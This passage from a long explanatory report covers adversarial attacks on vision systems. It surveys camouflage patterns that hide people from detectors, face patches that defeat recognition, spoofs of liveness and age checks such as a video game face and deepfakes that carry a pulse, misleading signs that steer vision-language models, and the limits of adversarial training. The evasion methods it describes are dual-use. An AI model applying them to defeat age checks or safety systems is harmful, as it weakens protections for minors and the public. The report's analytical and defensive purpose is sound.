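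In their simulated tests, the detector missed people wearing the computed pattern 95.9 per cent of the time at 3 metres and 60.8 per cent at 9 metres. For a random camouflage pattern, the figure rose from 16.8 to 32.2 per cent, presumably because people who appear smaller are harder to detect whatever they wear. The computed pattern's advantage over the random one therefore fell from 79 percentage points to 29. At 9 metres, a person takes up a ninth of the picture area they do at 3 metres, so much of the pattern's detail is lost.

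A test with thermal cameras found a similar limit. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, volunteers wore clothes with insulating patches in computed positions. The detector YOLOv9 missed them 80 per cent of the time indoors and 77 per cent outdoors, compared with 27 and 23 per cent when the patches were placed randomly, and 7 and 8 per cent when the volunteers wore ordinary clothes. The computed patches quickly became less effective beyond 8 metres.

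A per-frame success rate can overstate how well a pattern hides someone throughout a video. In 200 real video clips, YOLOv3 missed the person wearing Zhou and colleagues' pattern in 86.2 per cent of frames on average, but it missed them in every frame in only 39.6 per cent of clips. If frames were independent, the wearer would have a 23 per cent chance of avoiding detection for even ten frames (0.862 to the power of ten). The whole-clip result is better because consecutive frames are alike, so failures cluster. Still, a guard who needs only one detection would have caught the wearer in about 60 per cent of the clips.

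The definition of success also varies between papers. A detector draws a box around each person and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested clothes on two actors turning in circles and ignored boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or less. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 0.3. A person detected with a confidence of 0.4 would count as hidden under the first rule but not necessarily under the second.

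Results for the same attack also differ widely. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a clothing pattern from 2022 called AdvTexture hid the wearer in 81 per cent of frames. Wang and colleagues used a different detector and different camera positions and got 39 per cent, or 97 per cent when they repeated the pattern over all the clothing. Most published figures come from the people who designed the attack, so independent tests of the newer patterns might show similar differences.

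*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the smallest of these tests. From an approaching car, researchers filmed only one pedestrian, who stood still and faced the camera. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they had a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when the same kind of sheet had a computed patch on it.

Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one does not rule out such attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports success against detectors that combine images from both.

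### Tests of patterns on faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues show most clearly how much weaker an attack can be on a real face than in an edited photo. They used an image generator to add computed patterns to photos, and their best pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten face recognition models to 26 per cent. They then painted that pattern on 20 volunteers. Across 1,120 photos from one session, average accuracy was 99.5 per cent without paint, 94.9 per cent with a random pattern, and 80.2 per cent with the computed one.

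Another computed pattern had seemed much weaker than the best one on generated images, where accuracy was 69 per cent, but it did almost as well on real faces, at 82.8 per cent. The two patterns ranked in the same order on both sets of images, but the gap between them was much larger on the generated ones.

With the most effective pattern painted on, the ten models averaged 80.2 per cent accuracy, but few were close to that average. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent for one version of FaceNet, an older model, and stayed above 90 per cent for several others.

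Kaznacheev and colleagues computed a grey forehead patch without looking inside ArcFace, the face recognition model they attacked. Their program added random blobs to a blank patch, submitted each version to the model, and kept the blob that most reduced the similarity between two photos of the same person. They estimate that this takes about 10,000 queries, which would be impractical at a guarded entrance, but an attacker can run them at home on a copy of a public model.

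Ten people then wore the patch and walked towards a camera, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of frames, depending on the lighting and the set of reference faces. FaceNet, which was not used to compute the patch, misidentified them in 92 to 99 per cent.

The digital tests suggest that this result reflects FaceNet's sensitivity to almost any change to the forehead rather than exceptionally good transfer. In those tests, a piece of another person's forehead, with no computation, defeated FaceNet in 68 per cent of cases and ArcFace in 6 per cent. The computed patch defeated them in 86 and 81 per cent, so the computation accounted for much less of the effect on FaceNet than on ArcFace. The physical test did not include an uncomputed patch for comparison.

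In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues attacked a commercial face recognition camera without being able to inspect its software. They computed patterns on three other models, and five volunteers displayed them on a phone held near the mouth. The best version stopped the camera from recognising the volunteers in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for earlier methods. All the published rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests that each is based on 25 outcomes. If so, 56 per cent is 14 out of 25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 37 to 73 per cent.

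The table compares the physical tests that give a success rate and the number of people or clips tested. For Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the success rate is the share of recognition attempts that failed.

| Test | People or footage | Target | Success of computed pattern | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 clips | YOLOv3 | 86% of frames, 40% of whole clips | None with real clothes |
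| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 people | Ten face recognition models | 20% | Random paint, 5% |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 people | ArcFace | 63–72% of frames | None in the physical test |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 people | Commercial camera | 56% | Earlier patches, 24–28% |

### Expression, drowsiness and posture

None of the volunteers in these tests were trying to change how a classifier judged their expression, alertness or posture. Most published attacks on such judgements are digital.

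*Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) applies the loss-maximising objective described above to facial expressions. It cites earlier research in which patches made software classify anger as happiness, or sadness as a neutral expression. Its own patches are added digitally to photos of celebrities, so they don't have to work when printed, under different lighting or on a moving face. The paper's formula describes the model as an identity classifier but the label as one of emotion and gender, so it is unclear what the patch is supposed to change.

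*Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) attacked models that classify drivers as drowsy or awake. The attacker could see only the predicted class, and kept changing each drowsy sample until the model classified it as awake or 30 rounds had passed. This attack also changed only the data, so it shows that someone who can alter a system's input may be able to stop the alarm from sounding, but not that a driver could do so with a pattern on their face.

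Unlike a pattern on clothing, a physical pattern meant to fool expression software would have to leave the face detectable while changing how the software reads it, even as the face moves with every expression. A pattern on the forehead may also cover the brow, one of the main cues to pain. A test would therefore need to compare the pattern with a plain patch of the same size. Otherwise, researchers could credit the computed pattern with an effect that came simply from covering part of the face.

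How often the pattern has to work depends on how the system combines frames. Suppose a drowsy driver's eyes are closed 30 per cent of the time and the alarm sounds when the measured share reaches 15 per cent. A pattern that made the software read closed eyes as open in slightly more than half of the frames where they are closed would keep the alarm silent. Someone trying to walk past a guard's camera has to be missed in every frame, so the same success rate could be useless there.

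Patterns that hide people could also prevent software from judging their posture. Many systems detect a person before estimating the position of the limbs, so software that misses a soldier can't detect that his hands are up. This may protect him from a weapon that attacks only people it has detected. But a weapon that attacks a vehicle or a building after checking whether anyone nearby is surrendering could miss his surrender and kill him.

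### Why success falls outside the laboratory

Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined why their patterns worked less well on skin than in generated images. The paint lowered the models' similarity scores for photos of the same person, but often not by enough to cross the threshold. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easy, so the scores started well above the threshold.

Poor conditions can therefore help an attacker as well as hinder one. A blurred or badly lit face may already be close to the threshold, so a small change is enough to cross it, although the same blur can destroy the pattern. Several of the painted volunteers said informally, outside the measurements, that their phones would no longer unlock by face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones apply a stricter threshold, and so leave a smaller margin, because letting in a stranger is such a serious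 error.

Most of the ways everyday use differs from a test make clothing attacks harder. Researchers choose the detector, know roughly where the camera will be, and film cooperative volunteers. A person on the street may not know which model is running or when its operator last replaced it, and can't keep within 8 metres of every camera. Other people or a coat may also block the pattern.

Simpler ways of hiding can work better than a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues admit that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint, and a cardboard box was enough to hide two of the Marines. But covering up only helps people who want the system to find nothing. It doesn't help a teenager trying to pass an age check, because she can't get an account if she hides her face.

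## Photos, masks, injected video and faked pulses

Age checks that estimate age from a face can be deceived if a teenager presents someone else's. She might hold up a photo, play a video on a second phone, or send the app a file in place of live camera footage. Liveness checks are meant to stop all of these. They don't estimate age, but the age check depends on them because even a perfect estimate is useless if the face belongs to someone else.

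### In front of the lens or behind it

In a *presentation attack*, the attacker puts something such as a printed photo, a tablet or a silicone mask in front of a genuine camera. An *injection attack* replaces the camera's output with other images. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes both, but the tests its authors ran for NIST covered only defences against presentation attacks. They note that software on personal devices can't readily tell a physical camera from a virtual one, a program that supplies images as if they came from a lens and sensor.

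A check on the scene cannot stop every injected video by itself. Suppose a man passes the check honestly and somebody keeps a copy of the video. If an attacker later injects that copy, the check accepts it, because it gives the same answer for the same video. A better check of the scene would not help, because nothing in the picture is fake.

The system therefore needs information that an old recording can't contain. It could, for example, ask for a head movement chosen at random for that session, or require a cryptographic signature that the camera's hardware adds to each image. But a signature only shows that the image came from that camera, which may have been pointing at a tablet. To stop both kinds of attack, a service has to check the scene and the camera.

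Age checks make the second task harder because they usually run on the user's own phone or laptop. The chat platform Discord tells users that the video for its age estimate never leaves their device, according to GamesRadar+'s *UK's controversial online safety law requires Discord users to scan their face*. This protects users' privacy, but Discord has to trust a result computed on a device the user controls.

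### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive check analyses a photo or video for traces of the material a fake is made of, without asking the user to do anything. Paper and silicone lack some of the fine texture of skin and reflect light differently. A photo of a screen may show moiré, a pattern of bands that appears when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's. A flat, glossy surface also produces reflections that a rounded face would not, and sometimes the edge of the tablet or the fingers holding it are visible.

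These traces depend on the material, so a better screen, a closer crop or a more skin-like mask weakens them. Blur and compression can also erase fine traces. They remove texture from genuine photos as well, so an honest user's photo from a cheap camera may look more like a fake.

An active check requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some systems instead flash a sequence of colours on the screen and test whether the face reflects them in the right order. These checks offer protection because an attacker can't predict the correct response. If the system prompts the user for three movements in a row and picks each at random from four, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, so a recording of one of them has a 1 in 64 chance of matching.

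That advantage disappears when the attacker can control the fake in real time, because an animated character or a live face swap can perform any of the 64 sequences on request. Coloured light is harder to imitate, because the fake must show the right reflection at the right moment, but software that draws a face can in principle draw the reflected light too.

### Missed attacks and rejected users

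The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER), or missed-attack rate, is the share of attacks that a check accepts as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER), or false-rejection rate, is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks.

In NIST's test, each algorithm gave every image a score between −1, for certainly genuine, and +1, for certainly an attack. With a threshold T, the rates are

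APCER = attacks that score below T / all attacks,

BPCER = genuine attempts that score T or more / all genuine attempts.

The table shows an invented check that faces 200 attacks and 1,000 genuine users.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | APCER | Genuine users rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 15% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1% | 120 | 12% |

A bank might choose the lowest threshold, because it loses more from fraud than from annoying a few customers. An airport might choose the highest for its gates, where nearly everyone is honest and queues build quickly. A vendor that quotes only one of the two error rates tells the buyer little, since any check can bring one of them to zero by rejecting everybody or nobody.

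An average over all attacks can also hide a complete failure against one type of attack. Suppose that 190 of the 200 attacks used photos and 10 used masks, and that the ten attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 were the ten that used masks. The overall missed-attack rate is still 5 per cent, but the rate for masks is 100 per cent. Testers therefore report the rate separately for each type of attack.

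Both rates describe single attempts, and a rejected teenager can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, she would have a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. Attempts with the same photo are probably not independent, so many may fail for the same reason, but a new photo gives her a new chance.

### What public tests have found

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers in early 2023, on roughly 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still photos. Descriptions of every attack were already public, so the developers could have prepared. But NIST did not disclose most of the attacks it had chosen, to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. Afterwards it named only the attacks that several developers' algorithms detected well. The table gives the best result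 for each impersonation attack.

| Attack | Photos | Missed when 1% of genuine users are rejected | Genuine users rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Print or screen, close-up | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
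| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results. The one that missed only 0.5 per cent of the close-up prints and screens missed 42 per cent of type 4. The perfect score on 207 photos of silicone masks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, even if every photo counts as an independent test.

Every algorithm made more errors on the close-ups, which showed the same kind of attack but were cropped to exclude the edges of the print or tablet and the subject's hands. One of the four algorithms that had missed no prints or screens in the wider view dropped out of the best ten on the close-ups, so it missed at least about 6 per cent of them. It had presumably learned to rely on hands and frames as well as traces of paper and pixels.

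The algorithms generally did worse at catching people who were trying to avoid recognition rather than impersonate someone. The best of them missed 62 per cent of type 4 attacks in that test, at the same false-rejection rate of 1 per cent. Video helped some algorithms. Of 79 attacks that NIST had both filmed and photographed, one algorithm missed 9 per cent in the stills and 3 per cent in the videos.

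NIST ran the software on stored images, with no live users, prompts to move, depth or infrared sensors, or injected video. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later ran broader tests at a facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the earlier of these DHS tests covered identity documents and face matching as well as liveness checks, and kept the suppliers anonymous.

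Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers the newer test, whose results came out in March 2026. Eight of the twelve passive systems met the minimum standard for not rejecting genuine users, but only one met the standard for catching attacks, compared with three of the six active systems. Some of the passive systems may have failed because their vendors set lenient thresholds, letting more attacks through to avoid losing honest customers.

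The one successful passive system, from the American company Paravision, missed 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3 per cent, rejected 4.8 per cent and took 23 seconds. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, the active system that missed no attacks was Identy.io's, but it rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users, above the test's limit of 5 per cent.

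Paravision's product chief took the results as evidence that passive checks are no longer the weaker kind. His own product's result supports that claim, but the results of eleven of the twelve passive systems contradict it. The published results don't name the companies, so those that identify themselves tend to be the ones that did well. A platform may have to ask its supplier how it did.

### Why age checks need their own detectors

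These tests mostly concern identity checks, where the fake has to resemble a particular person. An age check accepts any face that looks old enough, so an attacker can use a stranger's photo from the internet or a photo filtered to look like someone else. Neither would work against a system that compares the face with a passport.

In *Vulnerability of Face Age Verification to Replay Attacks*, Korshunov, George and colleagues, all at the Swiss institute Idiap, tested how such attacks affect existing defences. They sharpened 3,504 photos from the UTKFace collection with a face-restoration program, displayed them on a tablet and filmed the tablet with three phones. They ran age estimators on both the original photos and the filmed copies.

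The estimators did almost equally well on the originals and the copies. The researchers measured how accurately each model sorted faces into seven age groups with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added members of a group and is 1 for a perfect result. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.60 on the originals and from 0.51 to 0.60 on the copies. One model did slightly better on the copies from one phone. An age estimator isn't trained to detect a tablet, so it gives no warning when a face is shown on one.

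The second experiment used two detectors built for identity checks. Their average error, the mean of the missed-attack and false-rejection rates, was 2.1 and 7.5 per cent on the benchmark they had been trained for. On the age photos it rose to between 35 and 63 per cent, depending on the phone and the threshold, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

An average error above 50 per cent means that a detector flagged genuine photos more often than fake ones. In the worst result, 63 per cent, the gap was about 27 percentage points. This is probably because the "genuine" photos were taken from the internet, many at low resolution, and weren't selfies. The fakes had passed through a phone camera, like the genuine faces in a typical liveness dataset.

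The experiment therefore changed both the attacks and the genuine images, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Real age checks take a fresh picture, so a detector would probably reject fewer honest users than it did here. According to Korshunov and colleagues, the data used to train liveness detectors also includes almost no children. Testing the detectors on the same fakes and on live selfies of children and adults would better estimate how they perform in practice.

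### The video game character

On 25 July 2025, the day British age-check rules came into force for many services, a Discord user posted screenshots that appeared to show the platform accepting a video game character as an adult. The character, from Death Stranding, is a detailed digital copy of the actor Norman Reedus. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked with video game* (2025) reported the claim the same day.

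Discord's age check asked users to open and close their mouths, which PC Gamer found seemed to weed out still pictures such as magazine covers. But Death Stranding lets players change the character's expression, so the character could meet the request. Windows Central also passed the check, and its *How Death Stranding helps bypass UK age verification* reports that a still image on a monitor was enough for the first step. Neither outlet counted failed attempts, so their tests show that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

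The age estimate was arguably right, since the face belonged to a man in his fifties. The liveness check, which relied on one simple, predictable movement, failed. Biometric Update names Persona and k-ID as the suppliers in the Reddit and Discord cases and replies to critics that liveness detection can generally prevent such spoofs (*Increasing adoption forces facial age estimation to retread familiar debates*). That may be true of good products, but Discord's check already included basic liveness detection and didn't prevent this spoof.

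Yoti, a British company that sells age estimation, makes a similar case in a general statement about its own products. It says they test separately whether the face is old enough, whether it belongs to a real person and whether the image came from the device's camera, all within about a second. It says that beating these tests is extremely difficult but not impossible, and that for most age checks the effort would outweigh the reward. It gives no error rates. Two prototypes that Yoti submitted to NIST's 2023 test did not rank in the top ten for any impersonation attack on still photos, though its current products may be better.

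The argument about effort also holds only if each attacker has to start from scratch. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reports on a later program whose creator says it passes the check using a 3D model of a man, which users control from a web browser. If this is true, one skilled person did the work and later users have to do almost nothing. The supplier can respond by recognising that model, and somebody would then have to make a new one.

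Privacy protections complicate this response. PC Gamer notes that a service which keeps no record of the face can't find out later whose it was. It also couldn't detect that people had used the same fictional man's face to verify a thousand accounts.

### Evidence on injected video

Injection attacks have fewer public measurements than presentation attacks. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, sets out how to test defences against them, much as ISO/IEC 30107-3 does for fakes shown to the camera. In May 2026 the biometrics company Aware reported that no injection attack had got past its software when the testing laboratory BixeLab evaluated it under this specification, according to ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards*. Aware was describing its own product, and without knowing the number and variety of attacks, we can't tell whether the defence was strong or the test was easy.

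Researchers have also begun to train single detectors to catch both physical and digital fakes. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) introduces a dataset of 18,250 genuine videos of 2,875 people and 679,097 forged videos, which cover 14 kinds of physical attack and 40 kinds of digital attack. A competition based on the dataset drew 137 teams, 12 of which reached the final. A detector trained this way may recognise a deepfake whether it is shown to a real camera or injected through a virtual one. It still can't recognise an injected copy of a genuine session, because nothing in that video is forged.

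### Reading a pulse from skin

A heartbeat seems like better proof of life than a blink, since people can't produce one on request and photos don't have one. *Remote photoplethysmography* (rPPG) measures it with an ordinary colour camera. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin of the face changes colour as the volume of blood in it rises and falls with each beat, though too slightly for most people to see.

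Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, describe one way to extract this signal. Their software locates the face in every frame and divides it into 918 triangles, which it warps to fixed positions so that head movements don't look like colour changes. It averages the colour over the face and combines the red, green and blue values in a way that reduces the influence of skin tone and lighting. A filter then keeps only variations between 0.7 and 3 cycles per second. A pulse in beats per minute is

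60 × frequency in cycles per second,

so this range covers 42 to 180 beats. The software calculates how strong each frequency is, subtracts the same measurement for the background, and takes the strongest remaining frequency as the pulse. The subtraction matters because lamps and compression can also flicker at a regular rate. In one recording the background contained a strong false signal at about 150 beats per minute, while the person's heart was beating at 59.

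The pulse estimate was less accurate with shorter video. The differences between the estimate and the true pulse had a standard deviation of 1.4 beats per minute with ten seconds of video and 4.2 with five. The age check that Yoti describes takes about a second, in which a resting heart beats once or perhaps twice, so adding a pulse test would make the check much slower.

Researchers first used rPPG, which measures a pulse from changes in skin colour, to detect presentation attacks in 2016. According to *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020), it easily exposes photos, which show no regular variation, and most masks, which cover the skin, except perhaps very thin ones. But a good video of a real face also records the colour changes, so rPPG would detect a pulse in a replay unless the video was too poor to preserve the signal.

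Vir Phoha, a biometrics researcher interviewed for Syracuse University in *The Spoofing Problem* (Lovell, 2025), doubts that ordinary computer cameras have the hardware to test for signs of life such as blood flow. Research on rPPG shows that a colour camera can be enough in good conditions, but Seibold and colleagues had an industrial camera, steady studio lights and seated subjects. A teenager in a dim bedroom, filmed by a cheap webcam that compresses the video heavily, would give a much weaker signal.

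### Deepfakes that inherit a heartbeat

Several research groups also proposed using the pulse to detect deepfakes, on the assumption that generating a new face destroys the tiny colour changes. But Ciftci and colleagues found in 2020 that their detector separated real from fake videos better when it used frequencies of 4.68 to 15 cycles per second than when it used the range of the human pulse. Those frequencies correspond to 281 to 900 beats a minute, which is faster than a human heart beats, so the detector was not measuring a heartbeat in that range. It may have learned differences in noise or compression, which is another shortcut.

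Seibold and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They filmed twelve people, some of whom wore medical sensors that recorded their heart activity. From these recordings they made 858 deepfakes by swapping faces between pairs of people, and another 32 with a program designed for live face swapping. In both cases a *driver* video supplied the head movements and expressions, and the software replaced the face.

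The deepfakes had a pulse that came from the driver. In the genuine videos, the estimated heart rate differed from the measured one by an average of 1.80 beats per minute. In the deepfakes, it differed from the driver's by 1.85 beats in the first set and 3.24 in the second. The rises and falls also correlated with those in the driver video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the first set and 0.89 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The signal was weaker relative to the noise than in the originals, but still strong enough to detect.

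A face swap redraws the driver's face frame by frame and preserves much of the shading, so the small colour changes caused by the pulse apparently carry over without anyone adding them. Other researchers have shown that software can also insert or alter a pulse deliberately.

A pulse check on a live face-swap video would correctly detect a living person, but it doesn't test whether the face belongs to that person. If a 15-year-old used a live face swap to look 30, the software would find her pulse in a face that isn't hers.

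The evidence is strongest for the researchers' own recordings. On older public collections of deepfakes, the correlation varied widely, in one case from −0.23 to 0.91, and poor video quality made some estimates implausible. For another large collection, the researchers could not identify the exact driver videos, so they could only show that most fakes contained something resembling a pulse. The results still refute the general claim that deepfakes have no pulse, because an attacker needs only one good method that preserves it.

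Seibold and colleagues suggest looking at where blood flows in the face, not only at how fast the heart beats. A pulse wave reaches different parts of the face at slightly different moments, and a swapped face may not reproduce that pattern. In a first experiment on part of their own data, a detector that used maps of blood flow reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.874. That is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but far from sufficient for a gate that millions of people use. Seibold and colleagues also expect attackers to start imitating the pattern.

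### Words as false cues

Written text in a scene can deceive vision-language models, general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text. These models learn to read as well as to recognise objects, and the two abilities can conflict. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, an early model that links pictures with text, classified the apple as an iPod.

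Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *SCAM* (Westerhoff et al., 2025) contains 1,162 photos of objects beside notes with a misleading word. The words made many current models considerably less accurate, though models with a larger language component were less affected. In *CHAI*, Burbano et al. (2025) searched for the most effective wording for misleading signs, then placed the signs in scenes viewed by models that control vehicles. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5 per cent of cases against a drone system that tracks cars, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 68.1 per cent against a drone choosing a place to land. In the tracking test, a sign on the roof could make the system mistake an ordinary car for a police car. A false emblem might similarly make a weapon mistake a troop carrier for an ambulance.

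None of these tests involved judging a person's state, so they apply only by analogy. An age check that crops the picture to the face removes most places where a sign could go, though a number on a birthday badge might influence a general-purpose model that receives the whole selfie. A drone that judges surrender can't rely on cropping, because it needs to see the hands, the weapon and the surroundings. Ignoring all text would also be unsafe, since soldiers may announce a real surrender in writing, as the Russians with the cardboard sign did.

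## Training classifiers on attacks, and where it fails

Misleading signs, drawn beards and computed patterns all exploit what a model learned from its training data. An obvious remedy is to add such pictures to the data with their correct labels, which is called *adversarial training*. It has held up better than most defences against computed changes, but mainly against the kinds of change that its developers anticipated.

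### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. As with the patterns on clothing, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible. The developer then chooses the model's weights, θ, to keep that worst loss as small as possible on average:

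minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, S the set of allowed changes, L the loss and E the average over the training data.

In each round of training, the software first attacks the current model by following the slopes of the loss in small steps, as for computed patterns. It starts from a small random change to the photo, often takes ten steps, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Then it adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to label the attacked photo correctly. The next round attacks the adjusted model, so the attacks adapt as the model changes.

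The three-feature model used earlier to explain computed patterns can show both halves. Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and it reports a person when the total is above zero. Suppose a photo of a person has the features 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.6. If the attacker may change each feature by 0.2, the worst result is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, and the score falls to −0.1. A simple update adds half of each attacked feature to its weight, making the weights 2.15, −0.6 and 0.6. The original photo now scores 0.955, and the worst change takes off

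0.2 × (2.15 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.67.

The attacked photo therefore scores 0.285, and the model still classifies it as showing a person. Real updates are much smaller, and training on photos without people moves the weights in the opposite direction, which keeps the model from soon classifying every photo as showing a person.

If training made the worst loss small for every possible photo, no allowed change could fool the model. In practice, the software only approximates the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it always reached a similar loss. They inferred that other attacks that follow the slope of the loss would probably not do much better. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the approximation is close.

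### Scores on the standard benchmarks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. Their best model classified 46 per cent of the pictures correctly under their strongest attacks. Researchers now usually compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool.

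*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model on three of its benchmarks. The second column shows how far the attacker may change each colour value in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Benchmark | Largest change | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
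|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher figure for ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images, and it reached 71.0 per cent accuracy under attack, with the same limit of 4. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better by now.

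These limits allow only changes that people can barely see, yet the best CIFAR-10 model in the table still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked pictures. More computing power alone is unlikely to fix this. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and predicted that larger models and more data would raise this to a plateau near 90 per cent. Reaching that plateau with current methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

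Some of the remaining errors may arise because the attack changed what the picture appears to show, making its original label wrong. In a small test with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this was true of about 10 per cent of the attacked pictures, which were therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

A model that resists small changes may still classify pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), 60 people judged 1,008 pictures, each generated so that two adversarially trained models would label it differently. People chose between the two models' labels. Each of the four models tested agreed with people about half the time, whereas the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

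The models' result is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The two models in a pair always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them agreed with each human answer, and the average had to be about 50 per cent. Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to generate the pictures. They agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time.

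None of these benchmarks tests judgements of a person's state. Retraining by Sarridis and colleagues made age models more resistant to drawn stubble and lipstick, but it used four fixed kinds of drawing instead of searching for the worst change to each photo. One experiment on age is weak evidence that the method would work for expressions or drowsiness.

### The price in accuracy and computing

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on honest photos. A feature that differs by only 0.1 between two classes helps classify honest photos, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can make it indicate the wrong class, so training reduces its weight. Fine skin texture might be such a feature for an age estimator, although nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy the estimator would lose without it.

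Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the two often have different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss. A CIFAR-10 system that did this came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model.

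Training on attacks lowers accuracy on honest pictures, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy without an attack and 46.7 per cent under attack. If ordinary models of the same design get 81.6 per cent of honest pictures right and every attacked picture wrong, the robust models are more accurate overall only when more than about 15 per cent of pictures are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as a mistake on an honest picture, the break-even point falls to just under 2 per cent.

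Training also takes longer, because the software has to attack each photo before learning from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary step. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that the whole process takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computing by training mostly on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size pictures with stronger attacks. In a test with a smaller model, shrinking the pictures cut the computing by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points without an attack and 2.0 points under attack.

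### Attacks the training left out

The set S is a guess about what attackers will do. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They used a face recognition model that chose among ten people and correctly identified 98.9 per cent of unaltered photos. They trained several versions on photos with small changes to every pixel, then attacked each with computed patterns on eyeglass frames that covered 6.5 per cent of the picture.

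Even the most resistant version identified fewer than 40 per cent of the faces under strong attacks and fewer than 70 per cent in unaltered photos. This training did work against the changes it covered. When the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8, the original model got every face wrong, while a version trained on gradually larger changes got 74 per cent right. Against the glasses, that version did worse than the most resistant one.

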